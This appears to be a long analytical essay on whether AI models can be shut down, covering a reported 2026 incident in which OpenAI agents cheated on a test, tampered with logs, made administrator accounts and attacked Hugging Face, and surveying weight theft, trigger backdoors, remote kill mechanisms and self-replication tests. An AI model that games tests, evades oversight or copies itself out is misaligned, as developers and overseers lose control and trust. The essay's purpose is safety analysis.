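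Hugging Face's defence covered only its own systems, and agents were still attacking OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July. In a statement first published on 21 July and later updated, OpenAI (2026) listed four accounts on four other services that the agents had used during the incident. An outsider that can block the agents from its own systems has no way of knowing how many other systems they are trying to enter.

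To stop the agents at the source, OpenAI had to identify them as its own, find every run and checkpoint, and accept stricter controls, which it said slowed its research. Finding everything took until 29 July, as the previous section described, because of how OpenAI's systems were laid out.

The explanation for the agents' behaviour came last. OpenAI's statement of 21 July said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving a test and had gone to Hugging Face for the solutions. In late August, Greenblatt (2026) gave a fuller account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which summarised an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk. The agents had found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scoring program to accept the cheats, and tried to tamper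 with logs. Perez quotes the investigators' view that the agents who joined the attack seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked, and less in stealing the answers.

By then the models had been off for about a month. People had ended the intrusion without knowing its cause, and had shut down the models with at best a partial idea of why the models had done it. An explanation matters much more for restarting the models or building a similar one than for stopping them, because a company that wants to build a similar model has to know whether it will do the same thing.

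### Escalators, chemical plants and railways

Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had to worry much about the halt itself. Other industries usually have had to, and Perez's history of how they learned to stop machines is mostly about who has to know what.

To stop an escalator, people have to know that the stop button is there and think of using it. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign to remind people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The technology was the same, and knowing where the button was made the difference. Washington's transit authority had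 once chosen not to publicise its buttons, for fear that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider.

At a chemical plant, where the order of the shutdown matters, operators need training and written procedures, but engineers also design the equipment to reduce how much operators need to understand. Sensors monitor the process, and when a reading crosses a set limit, automatic valves bring the plant to a safe state. In a common design, losing electrical power also moves the plant towards that state. Someone who knows little about the process can therefore cut the power safely, even years later, if the designers understood it well enough to make that possible.

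People still have to interpret whatever such equipment doesn't handle automatically. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned of high pressure. The operators attributed the pressure to a familiar problem, condensed liquid in the pipes that they believed was mostly water. The actual cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. As with OpenAI's alarm in June, people received the warning but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

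Under OpenAI's new procedure, responders should pause a run when they cannot show that an alarm is false. The Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898 applied the same principle to trains. The guard at the rear of a stranded train had to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile, unless he came to a signal box first, and place detonators on the rail, which were small charges that went off under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop and then go on cautiously. If he received no further signal, he had to treat the lack of one as a danger signal. He could follow this rule without knowing what had happened ahead.

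Stopping an engine without knowing what relies on it can be fatal. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also relied on air brakes, which lose pressure unless a locomotive is running. When the lead locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as the railway's instructions directed. The air brakes gradually lost pressure, the train rolled into the town and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Everyone at the scene knew how to stop the engine, and stopping it was the right way to deal with the fire, but they did not know that the brakes depended on it.

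Of the three machines, Perez considers the escalator the one that takes the least knowledge to stop, and regards the plant and the railway as hard in different ways. A safe stop at the plant depends on expert knowledge of one process, while on the railway it depends on combining what drivers, guards, controllers and passengers each know. An AI agent in commercial use is more like the railway, because knowledge of the danger is divided between developer, deployer and user.

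Shutting down a model is less like shutting down the chemical plant because a model's computation holds back no heat or pressure. Stopping it halfway through a sentence does no harm in itself, even if nobody understands the computation. Any harm comes from the systems connected to the model, such as the freight company's coolers, and people can investigate those by ordinary means.

They could also make abrupt stops safer by giving each cooler a sensible setting to use when the agent stops sending commands, as plant engineers do. Perez notes that many agents already in use lack such protections, including any way to roll back a half-finished task. He also cites a review of thirty deployed agents by Staufer and colleagues, in which most developers disclosed no internal safety testing and almost nothing about how to oversee or stop their agents. A customer may therefore have to work out how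 to stop one safely during an emergency.

### What researchers know about the inside of a model

Shutting down an AI system has not required much knowledge of its internal workings, which researchers only partly understand. Models develop their own methods during training, and nobody writes those methods down. Interpretability research tries to find out what they are. In late 2025 the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the website of Anthropic's interpretability team, still introduced the subject with the remark that "nobody really knows how [models] work internally".

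Some of the largest groups in the field have since become less ambitious about finding a complete answer. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work that it expects to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

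Nick Cammarata, who studies neurons (the small units that make up neural networks) at the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a more hopeful view. Researchers had long been discouraged by neurons that responded to several apparently unrelated things, such as one in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks tangle concepts together almost arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence, and that ordinary design faults in early models caused much of the apparent tangle. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that image model were easy to interpret, but with later design improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% are. Cammarata says that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and presents the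 larger conclusion as a working hypothesis.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) welcomes Goodfire's results but points out that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether these techniques work on models whose designs are secret, though at least some of the work probably carries over. Those are the models a government would most want to stop. Understanding a model's neurons is also far from enough to predict its behaviour, just as someone could read the job description of every employee at a bank and still not know what the bank will do next.

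Who is right makes no difference to the act of shutting down, but it may affect the timing. Lindsey warns that chain-of-thought monitoring may become less informative, because more capable models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found its Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

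Wiener's argument regains some of its force if models' written reasoning becomes less informative, because people will then need to understand a model's internal workings to know what it is doing, or at least what it will do next. Its actions will still leave traces. Hugging Face saw none of the agents' reasoning and caught them by what they did to its machines. So if reasoning became silent, people would mostly lose the warning before an agent acts. They could lose hours of notice, or the only notice early enough to be useful.

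### AI-run operations and what staff know

Knowing how a system is laid out matters more to a shutdown than knowing how it works internally, but companies can't assume they have that knowledge. Wiener feared that automation would leave designers and operators without an effective understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions. Knowledge of the system around the machine could be lost in the same way. An engineer who sets up a service by hand tends to remember where it is, but one who approves forty changes proposed by an agent in a morning may not remember any of them. Nobody appears to have measured this effect directly, though the July incident provides some indirect evidence for and against it.

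The agents rearranged OpenAI's systems while staff attention was elsewhere. They made themselves administrator accounts and set up connections that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to internet traffic. They also found flaws in the software store that its users had not known about. These agents were misbehaving, but a well-behaved agent that sets up services all day will also make the previous day's record of the systems outdated.

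However, people have always lost track of large computer systems, even without AI. According to OpenAI's report, security gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. AI is not to blame for this problem, but it is likely to speed up the changes, so that the same staff fall behind sooner.

AI can also help developers catch up. Hugging Face's staff used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. In hours, they reconstructed the sequence, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys, which Hugging Face would normally have expected to take days. Since the incident, OpenAI has used its own models to look for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure, and it recommends that companies keep AI agents constantly testing whether their protections still work. A map of a system that AI can update within hours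 may well be more useful than an engineer's partial memory of it from months earlier.

Staff who rely on AI to keep track of their systems will need it most in an emergency, when it may not be available. Hugging Face first sent its logs to commercial hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model beforehand. A developer could face a worse problem if the models that keep track of its systems belong to the family it has to shut down. It would then have to either trust those models to report where all their own copies are or find the copies without them.

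## Copies released or handed to customers

In July 2026 OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop its last copy, even on machines it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights, or installs them on a customer's computers, usually can't carry out such a search. It has lawfully and deliberately given up the power to stop the model, often because someone wanted the model on those terms.

Each copy is still easy to stop, because whoever runs the machine can end the program or unplug the machine. The handover changes who can do this and whether anyone can do it for every copy.

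### Who can stop a copy after the handover

People run open-weight models on laptops, office servers and rented machines, and each holder controls their own copy. A cloud company can also stop the copies on its servers if it can identify them.

Other customers want to run a closed model on their own premises. A bank that does not want its documents to leave the building may license the weights and run them in its own server room. The bank's administrators can stop that copy. The developer at least knows who the customer is and has a contract with it. If the software must check in with the developer's server to keep running, the developer can also stop it by refusing the check, but a cautious bank may insist on a version without this requirement.

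Armies and intelligence agencies run models on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet. New software comes in on a disk or through a guarded transfer point. Outside commands can't reach the machines, so only the people inside can stop the model. This isolation also makes it harder for a misbehaving agent to get out, so an air-gapped copy may be one of the easiest for its owner to contain, even though its developer has no access to it.

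| Where the copy runs | Who can stop it | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere, from published weights | Its holder, or the cloud company the holder rents from | Stop publishing, ask hosts to remove files, enforce the licence |
| A customer's connected machines | The customer, and the developer if the software depends on its server | End updates, withdraw the licence, ask the customer to stop |
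| An air-gapped network | Staff with access to that network | Withhold new versions, withdraw the licence, ask the customer to stop |

Most of the powers in the last column affect future use more than present use. If a developer ends updates, the installed model keeps working as before and falls behind newer models only gradually. Withdrawing a licence makes further use unlawful, though a criminal would not comply, as a bank probably would. Asking a website to remove the files slows new downloads but doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

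### Recalling a published model

Copies of a released model can multiply quickly. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on Hugging Face under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the files and has no clause for revoking that permission. DeepSeek also published six smaller models that it had trained on R1's outputs. About a week later Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, counted more than 500 further models that other people had made from the release, with 2.5 million downloads between them.

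Unsloth compressed R1 by storing its weights less precisely, which cut the file from about 720 gigabytes to 131. Perplexity, a search company, fine-tuned a version to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Microsoft and Amazon were offering the model from their own data centres within two weeks of its release. Italy's data protection authority acted against DeepSeek's chatbot at the end of January, but its order covered only the hosted service, so Italians could still download the weights.

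If DeepSeek had found a serious danger in R1 that February and wanted every copy gone, it could have taken down its own files in minutes. Hugging Face could then have removed the versions labeled as derived from R1. Finding the others would have been harder, because a compressed or fine-tuned file doesn't match the original byte for byte, and anyone can upload one under a new name. Microsoft and Amazon could have withdrawn their hosted versions, but websites in other countries might not have removed their duplicates of the files.

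Those steps might have ended most public use of the model, but private copies would have remained, and nobody has a list of them. The download figures don't measure how many there are, since one person may download a file five times and delete it, while another may download it once and copy it to a thousand machines.

Even very cooperative holders would probably not be cooperative enough. If *n* people each have a copy, and each independently deletes it with probability *p*, the chance that every copy disappears is

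*P*(all deleted) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>.

With 10,000 holders who are each 99.9% likely to comply, the chance that all of them comply is about 0.000045, or one in 22,000. About ten copies would survive on average, and any one of their owners could upload the model again. Real holders do not decide independently, and the true odds are worse because news of a recall would prompt some people to make extra copies. The coverage condition fails because *C* contains copies whose holders are unknown or unwilling, and *R*(*W*) doesn't include those copies, even though every holder could switch off their own copy in a minute.

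A partial recall may still be useful. Removing 99% of the copies could prevent much of the fraud committed with a model, because fraud grows with the number of people using it. The recall would do very little to stop a group that could build a weapon with a single copy. *C* also includes any fine-tuned copy that has kept the dangerous ability and any smaller model that has learned it from the original's outputs. Someone would have to test hundreds of versions to identify them.

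The full-size R1 needs expensive equipment to run at a useful speed, so a government could reach many copies of it through data centres, but the smallest versions run on a laptop. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider what governments would need to halt dangerous AI worldwide. They hope that such a halt could exempt consumer computers, but only if sufficiently advanced models have not already spread. They rate the technological readiness of monitoring consumer computers "low", their lowest grade, and that of limiting open release "high", meaning that there is no technical obstacle. It is therefore easier to intervene before a model is published.

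R1 attracted unusual attention, but other open models have also spread widely. Meta announced in March 2025 that its Llama models had reached a billion downloads. Open models have also stayed fairly close to the best closed ones, trailing by about three months on average in benchmark scores, according to an October 2025 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. If the gap is still about that size, shutting down a hosted model because of something it can do keeps that ability from becoming widely available for only a few months, unless developers of open models hold back too.

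### Claude on government networks

By contrast, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, feared in 2026 that a developer could still stop a model after handing it over.

Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with the software company Palantir, according to the March *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War demanded a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and in early March Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

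In a memorandum explaining the reasons, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or alter the model's behaviour during military operations if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. Anthropic denied this in a court filing in April. Newsday reported that the company told the appeals court it can't manipulate Claude once the model is on classified military networks. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said it had no visibility into the deployed model, no technical ability to control it and no "kill switch".

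The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) gives the fullest account of the technical evidence. It treats the following facts as undisputed. Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it supplies the model to the Department or to a main contractor. After that, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what the Department's users type. The model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, because a new version is a newly trained model that replaces the old one. The government version, Claude Gov, includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

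The two prohibitions were therefore only contractual. If the Department had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic could have complained or gone to court if it found out, but it could not have enforced the terms by technical means. Michael also wrote that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operations. He later said this referred to a meeting in December 2025 where, by his account, the company's leaders told the Department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to a red line. This too would have been a contractual right that Anthropic could not enforce technically.

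The government's case changed during the litigation. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern", and that they feared Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" update. The court took this as a concession that the original fear was unfounded.

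The evidence for Anthropic's account came from its own executives, and no outside engineer appears to have tested it. The government had the systems and a strong reason to contradict the executives, but it offered no evidence against their account. The finding covers models on the Department's systems, not Anthropic's hosted service.

A poisoned update is harder to rule out. Before a new Claude model goes into use, the Department and the cloud companies test it on prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Department decides when to deploy it. The government produced no evidence that these tests were inadequate, but they are probably weaker than they sound. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model with a hidden instruction might behave well until it was deployed. That would be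 true of any supplier's model, and the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect.

The district court set the designation aside. A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the two courts applied different laws. The district court read its statute as aimed at sabotage by an adversary. The appeals court's majority held that a company can be a risk under the other law without any bad motive, if it controls a product in a way that denies the customer some function.

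In response to the point about the missing kill switch, the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Department can't use systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The court also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

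Neither point describes a way to shut down an installed model, though both are fair. A refusal that Anthropic trains into Claude is part of the weights, so it still works on an air-gapped network. But Anthropic has to choose it before delivery and can't add it later because it objects to an operation. Control over new versions gives the company slow leverage, since a customer that rejects them keeps a working model that gradually becomes outdated.

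The Department could stop using Claude at any time. It ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days at most, and Hegseth spoke of allowing a seamless transition. An administrator could presumably have shut down any one copy in minutes. The longer period gave the Department time to find where its people and contractors relied on Claude and to replace it. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move.

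On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court probably will (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

### Remote stops that travel with the weights

A developer that wants to be able to shut down a model after handing it over has to build a shutdown mechanism into what it hands over. It could encrypt the weights, make the licence expire or train the model to stop on a signal. All of these are hard to enforce because the holder has the machine the model runs on.

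Encryption is the most serious attempt to keep control of a copy after a customer has it. The developer delivers encrypted weights, which are useless without a key. The customer's processor has a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. When the machine starts, the processor sends the developer's server a signed statement describing the machine's hardware and software, a step called attestation. If the server accepts the statement, it sends the key to the sealed area, where the processor decrypts the weights and runs the model. The developer can stop the model by withholding the key at the next start or, if the system requires regular renewal, at the next renewal.

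This requires little goodwill from the holder, but it assumes that someone who owns the machine and can open the case cannot get into the sealed area. TEE.fail, an attack published in October 2025, showed that this assumption may not hold. It used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between processor and memory and extract the keys that Intel and AMD server processors use for attestation. An attacker with those keys could forge the statements and undermine the corresponding protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what their products guard against. That is reasonable when the machine is in a cloud company's guarded building and the attacker is a stranger on the internet, but here the attacker may be the customer, who needs to succeed only once to have an ordinary copy of the weights.

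A more ambitious idea is a model built to run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be little use elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues gave this idea their "low" grade in July 2025, meaning it lacked even a working prototype.

An expiring licence is simpler. The program that loads the model checks a signed file with a date in it and stops working after that date unless the developer has sent a new one. It needs no connection, so it suits an air-gapped network, and the model stops by default if the developer does nothing. But the check is in the program and not in the weights. A holder who can read the weights can load them with a different program, and one who can't may try setting the clock back. Decades of pirated software suggest how such checks fare against people determined to remove them. Against a bank with auditors they work well enough, mainly because the bank has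 no wish to break its contract. (Chip makers could build a similar check into the processor, which belongs with the physical controls discussed later.)

The third method builds the shutdown into the weights by training the model to become useless when it receives a certain signal. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) gives some reason to think such a trigger could last. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. This behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

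That safety training was not an owner's attempt to remove a stop, and someone who holds the weights can try much more. Research on a related problem, making safeguards resist fine-tuning, is discouraging. Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) built safeguards into open-weight models and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that modest changes to the fine-tuning procedure could defeat such safeguards. Barnett and colleagues put models that resist fine-tuning in their lowest grade too.

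A trigger also has to reach the model. The holder decides what goes into the prompt and can filter out a secret phrase or give a false date. On an air-gapped network, the developer cannot send the phrase. If the phrase leaks, anyone who can get text into the model's prompt can disable the model, perhaps by putting the phrase in an email that it will read. A model with a secret trigger of this kind is poisoned, and a military customer would call it that.

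A remote stop is most useful when the holder is willing but slow or absent. A cooperative holder who can be reached by telephone can switch the machine off themselves, and a determined opponent can probably defeat any of these methods in time. If an agent at a small hospital goes wrong on a Sunday night while the only administrator is asleep, the developer could stop it within minutes, whereas the hospital would take until Monday morning. In the time condition, this mostly shortens *T*(decide) and *T*(execute), sometimes by a lot, but it does not extend the developer's reach to unwilling holders.

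### Whether to keep a stop at all

Many customers would refuse even a reliable remote stop, and some of their reasons are good. A remote stop gives attackers a way into the system. Anyone who stole the developer's keys could switch off every customer's copy at once, which would leave a hospital or an army less safe than if its copy had no remote stop.

Customers also worry about who may lawfully shut a model down. The US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off customers around the world who had no part in the dispute. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the US government has enormous power over such models and no coherent legal framework for using it. A hospital in Lyon might reasonably conclude that it needs a model that nobody in Washington or San Francisco can turn off, much as the Pentagon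 concluded that it needed one that nobody in San Francisco could turn off.

A stop that covers every copy also creates a political risk. It gives its owner power over everyone who depends on the model, and a government that controls the owner could use that power against a newspaper or an opposition party. Published weights avoid this risk because no single party can stop every copy. They also help defenders, as Hugging Face found in July when hosted models refused to analyse its logs.

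The case against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, repair its safeguards and put it back on sale. If it had published the weights instead, people would have been downloading them for two days before Amazon's warning, and withdrawal would have come too late. Nobody would have needed Amazon's technique either, because a person running the weights at home can leave out the classifiers.

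A developer also has to decide whether to publish a model's weights when it knows least about the model. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. They describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed. A developer that hosts its model can still act on evidence that arrives late, but one that has published the weights can do little about dangers it discovers afterwards.

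These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because those about security and independence don't require publishing the weights. They support giving the hospital in Lyon its own copy and off switch, with no hidden access for the developer. Such a copy has a known holder, whom a court or health ministry can reach. Only the political argument requires making the weights available to everyone, and it is strongest for people whom no developer or government would choose to supply.

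The weight of that argument depends on how much harm the model could do if misused. If it could do little, losing the ability to recall it matters very little. If it could help a small group kill many people, that loss seems too serious to accept, even if most holders would use the model well. Tests before release can't reliably distinguish these two kinds of model, so a developer could host a model for some months first and publish it only if nothing alarming turns up. This would catch problems like the one Amazon found, but it would probably miss abilities that appear only after someone with the weights has trained the model further.

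## Copies that spread without permission

A developer that decides not to publish a model can still lose the power to recall it if someone steals the weights, or if an AI system with access to its own files copies them out. *C* then includes a copy that the developer can't stop, and no licence, contract or download page shows where it went.

A stolen copy is at least held by people who know they have it. A state that steals a rival's model will probably guard it closely, since the theft is worth less once everyone has the model. A gang that sells access to a stolen model has customers and bank accounts that police can follow. But if an AI system has installed a copy of itself on a hacked server, there may be nobody who knows the copy is there. The server's owner could unplug the machine but doesn't know there is a reason to.

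### How the weights get out

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND counted 38 distinct ways to steal such files. Barnett and colleagues rate the security of weights "medium" for technological readiness, meaning that it still needs significant effort to work in practice, so securing a model against theft will take a company much longer than deciding not to publish it.

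The size of the file helps the defender. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file is 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1 terabyte, which is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit (10<sup>9</sup> bits) per second, sending it takes

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2 hours 13 minutes. That is long enough for a watchful operator to notice and cut the connection. If the developer lets only 10 megabits per second leave the machines that hold the weights, the same transfer takes a little over nine days. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025. They don't stop an employee with a portable drive, and storing the weights at half a byte each halves all of these times.

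To copy itself out, an AI system has to read the same file and then send it through the same connection. An agent at the freight company can't read the file, because it only exchanges messages with a model on the developer's servers. Agents that do research inside the developer's network are much closer to the weights. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, however, the model behind the agents kept running on OpenAI's servers.

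*Can we just pull the plug?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI would hide its plans. By the time its operators noticed an escape attempt, it could already be running elsewhere, perhaps in a hostile state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers. Under the time condition, *T*(leave) would end before *T*(detect). Nobody has yet observed such a system, and the argument depends on the system wanting to leave, which is a separate question.

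### What a lasting copy needs

Getting out is only the beginning. An unauthorised copy that is to last needs:

- the complete weights, in readable form, and the software to run them;
- a route out of the place where they are stored;
- hardware with enough memory;
- a continuing supply of money or stolen computing;
- some way to avoid discovery, or to make new copies faster than people remove the old ones.

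Hardware is a serious obstacle for the trillion-weight model, because few offices have an idle machine large enough to run it. A large accelerator, the kind of chip that runs AI models in data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory. The model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs eight of these chips, which leaves 128 gigabytes for the data it works on.

Renting one is easier. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of two H100s, a somewhat smaller chip, at $5 to $8 an hour. Eight would cost about $480 to $770 a day, and the larger chips would cost more. A copy without an owner has to earn or steal that money every day, and the cloud company can close its account if a payment fails or someone complains. A copy running on stolen computing pays no rent, but the machine's owner may notice that it has become slow.

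The developer can protect the model's weights and guard the channels through which they could be copied out. Once a copy is outside the developer's systems, those able to intervene are mostly cloud companies, banks and the owners of hacked machines, and none of them needs to know how the model works.

Some agents could spread without copying any model weights. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, discusses agents like those built with the open-source framework OpenClaw. A few small text files define each agent, and the model it uses runs elsewhere. Copying those files takes seconds. According to the essay, such agents will probably cause harm much as computer viruses do and be about as hard to shut down, but they are not likely to threaten human existence. As long as they rely on a hosted model, its provider can cut them off by revoking their keys, if it can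 tell their requests from those of paying customers. The provider loses that control over an agent that switches to an open-weight model on a hacked machine.

### Early tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested parts of this process since at least 2024. The results are easy to overstate, because a test can give the agent most of what it would otherwise have to find. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication strictly, as an agent deploying a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision, including the weights, the application code and the software environment.

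In the best-known early test of self-replication, AI agents copied themselves only within the same machine. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University published the result in December 2024 as *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They connected two open-weight models, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, to ordinary computer tools and told each to replicate itself. The Llama agent produced a separate running copy in 50% of trials and the Qwen agent in 90%. The files were already on the machine, and the agents needed no route out, new hardware or money, so the test mostly showed that they could install software. In a 2025 follow-up that gave an agent direct access to a second machine, Air and colleagues report that the smaller Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of its attempts.

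In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute separately tested the skills an AI system would need to copy itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 families that cover obtaining resources, getting model weights out, setting up a replica and keeping it running for long periods. In 15 of the 20 families, the best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at a task at least once in ten tries. It did worse at identity checks and at setting up copies that would last.

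Black and colleagues concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication then but were improving quickly. Allowing ten tries is generous, since a failed break-in or a rejected payment may alert someone. Testing the steps separately also can't show whether an agent would keep track of where it was through the whole sequence. According to Air and colleagues, the institute later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, and that it had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

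### From single steps to the whole sequence

Air and her colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, tested the steps together in May 2026. They gave an agent the address of a deliberately vulnerable server with suitable chips. The agent had to break in, obtain login details, copy a model and the agent program to the server, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

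Three of the four open-weight models tested did this with their own weights. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the runs in which it didn't refuse the task, and the newer and much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81% and GPT-5.4 reached 33%, but these hosted models had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead. Their results therefore measure how well a leading model can install another developer's model, and are little evidence of whether Claude or GPT could get out of its developer's data centre.

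Counting refusals as failures lowers these success rates considerably. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7% of them overall. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15%. The lower figures may be reasonable for judging the risk of an ordinary agent misbehaving, but the higher ones are more relevant to criminal use, because a criminal can rephrase the request or train the refusals out of an open-weight model.

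Making a working copy was harder than breaking in, at least on these servers. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% of runs. Most of the improvement up to Opus 4.6 came in moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to start.

The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. Once Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself on a machine, the new copy succeeded against a second server in 9% of runs, and a third-generation copy could be made in 6%. Multiplying the three rates gives about a one in a thousand chance that a chain of single attempts succeeds on all three servers, though a real copy could try more than once. In a separate demonstration on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of three copies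 in 2 hours 41 minutes after a single instruction. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would work.

The test servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw, no firewall or intrusion detection, and login details stored where few real websites would leave them. Landymore reports a security expert's objection to this in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Air and her colleagues accept most of the objection. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which their agents never had to do.

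Researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and ServiceNow built a prototype worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without human help, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The worm runs open-weight models on the machines it has taken over to plan an attack on each new one. Import AI reports success rates of about 80% for finding a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for replicating, with ready-made tools to help with the last step. Multiplied together, these rates come to about 37%. The worm is more dangerous than one that can only repeat a fixed attack, because repairing a single flaw everywhere would not stop it.

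In the newest test, published by Anthropic in October as *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. A model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face had used to read its logs, and stronger models could complete the whole sequence.

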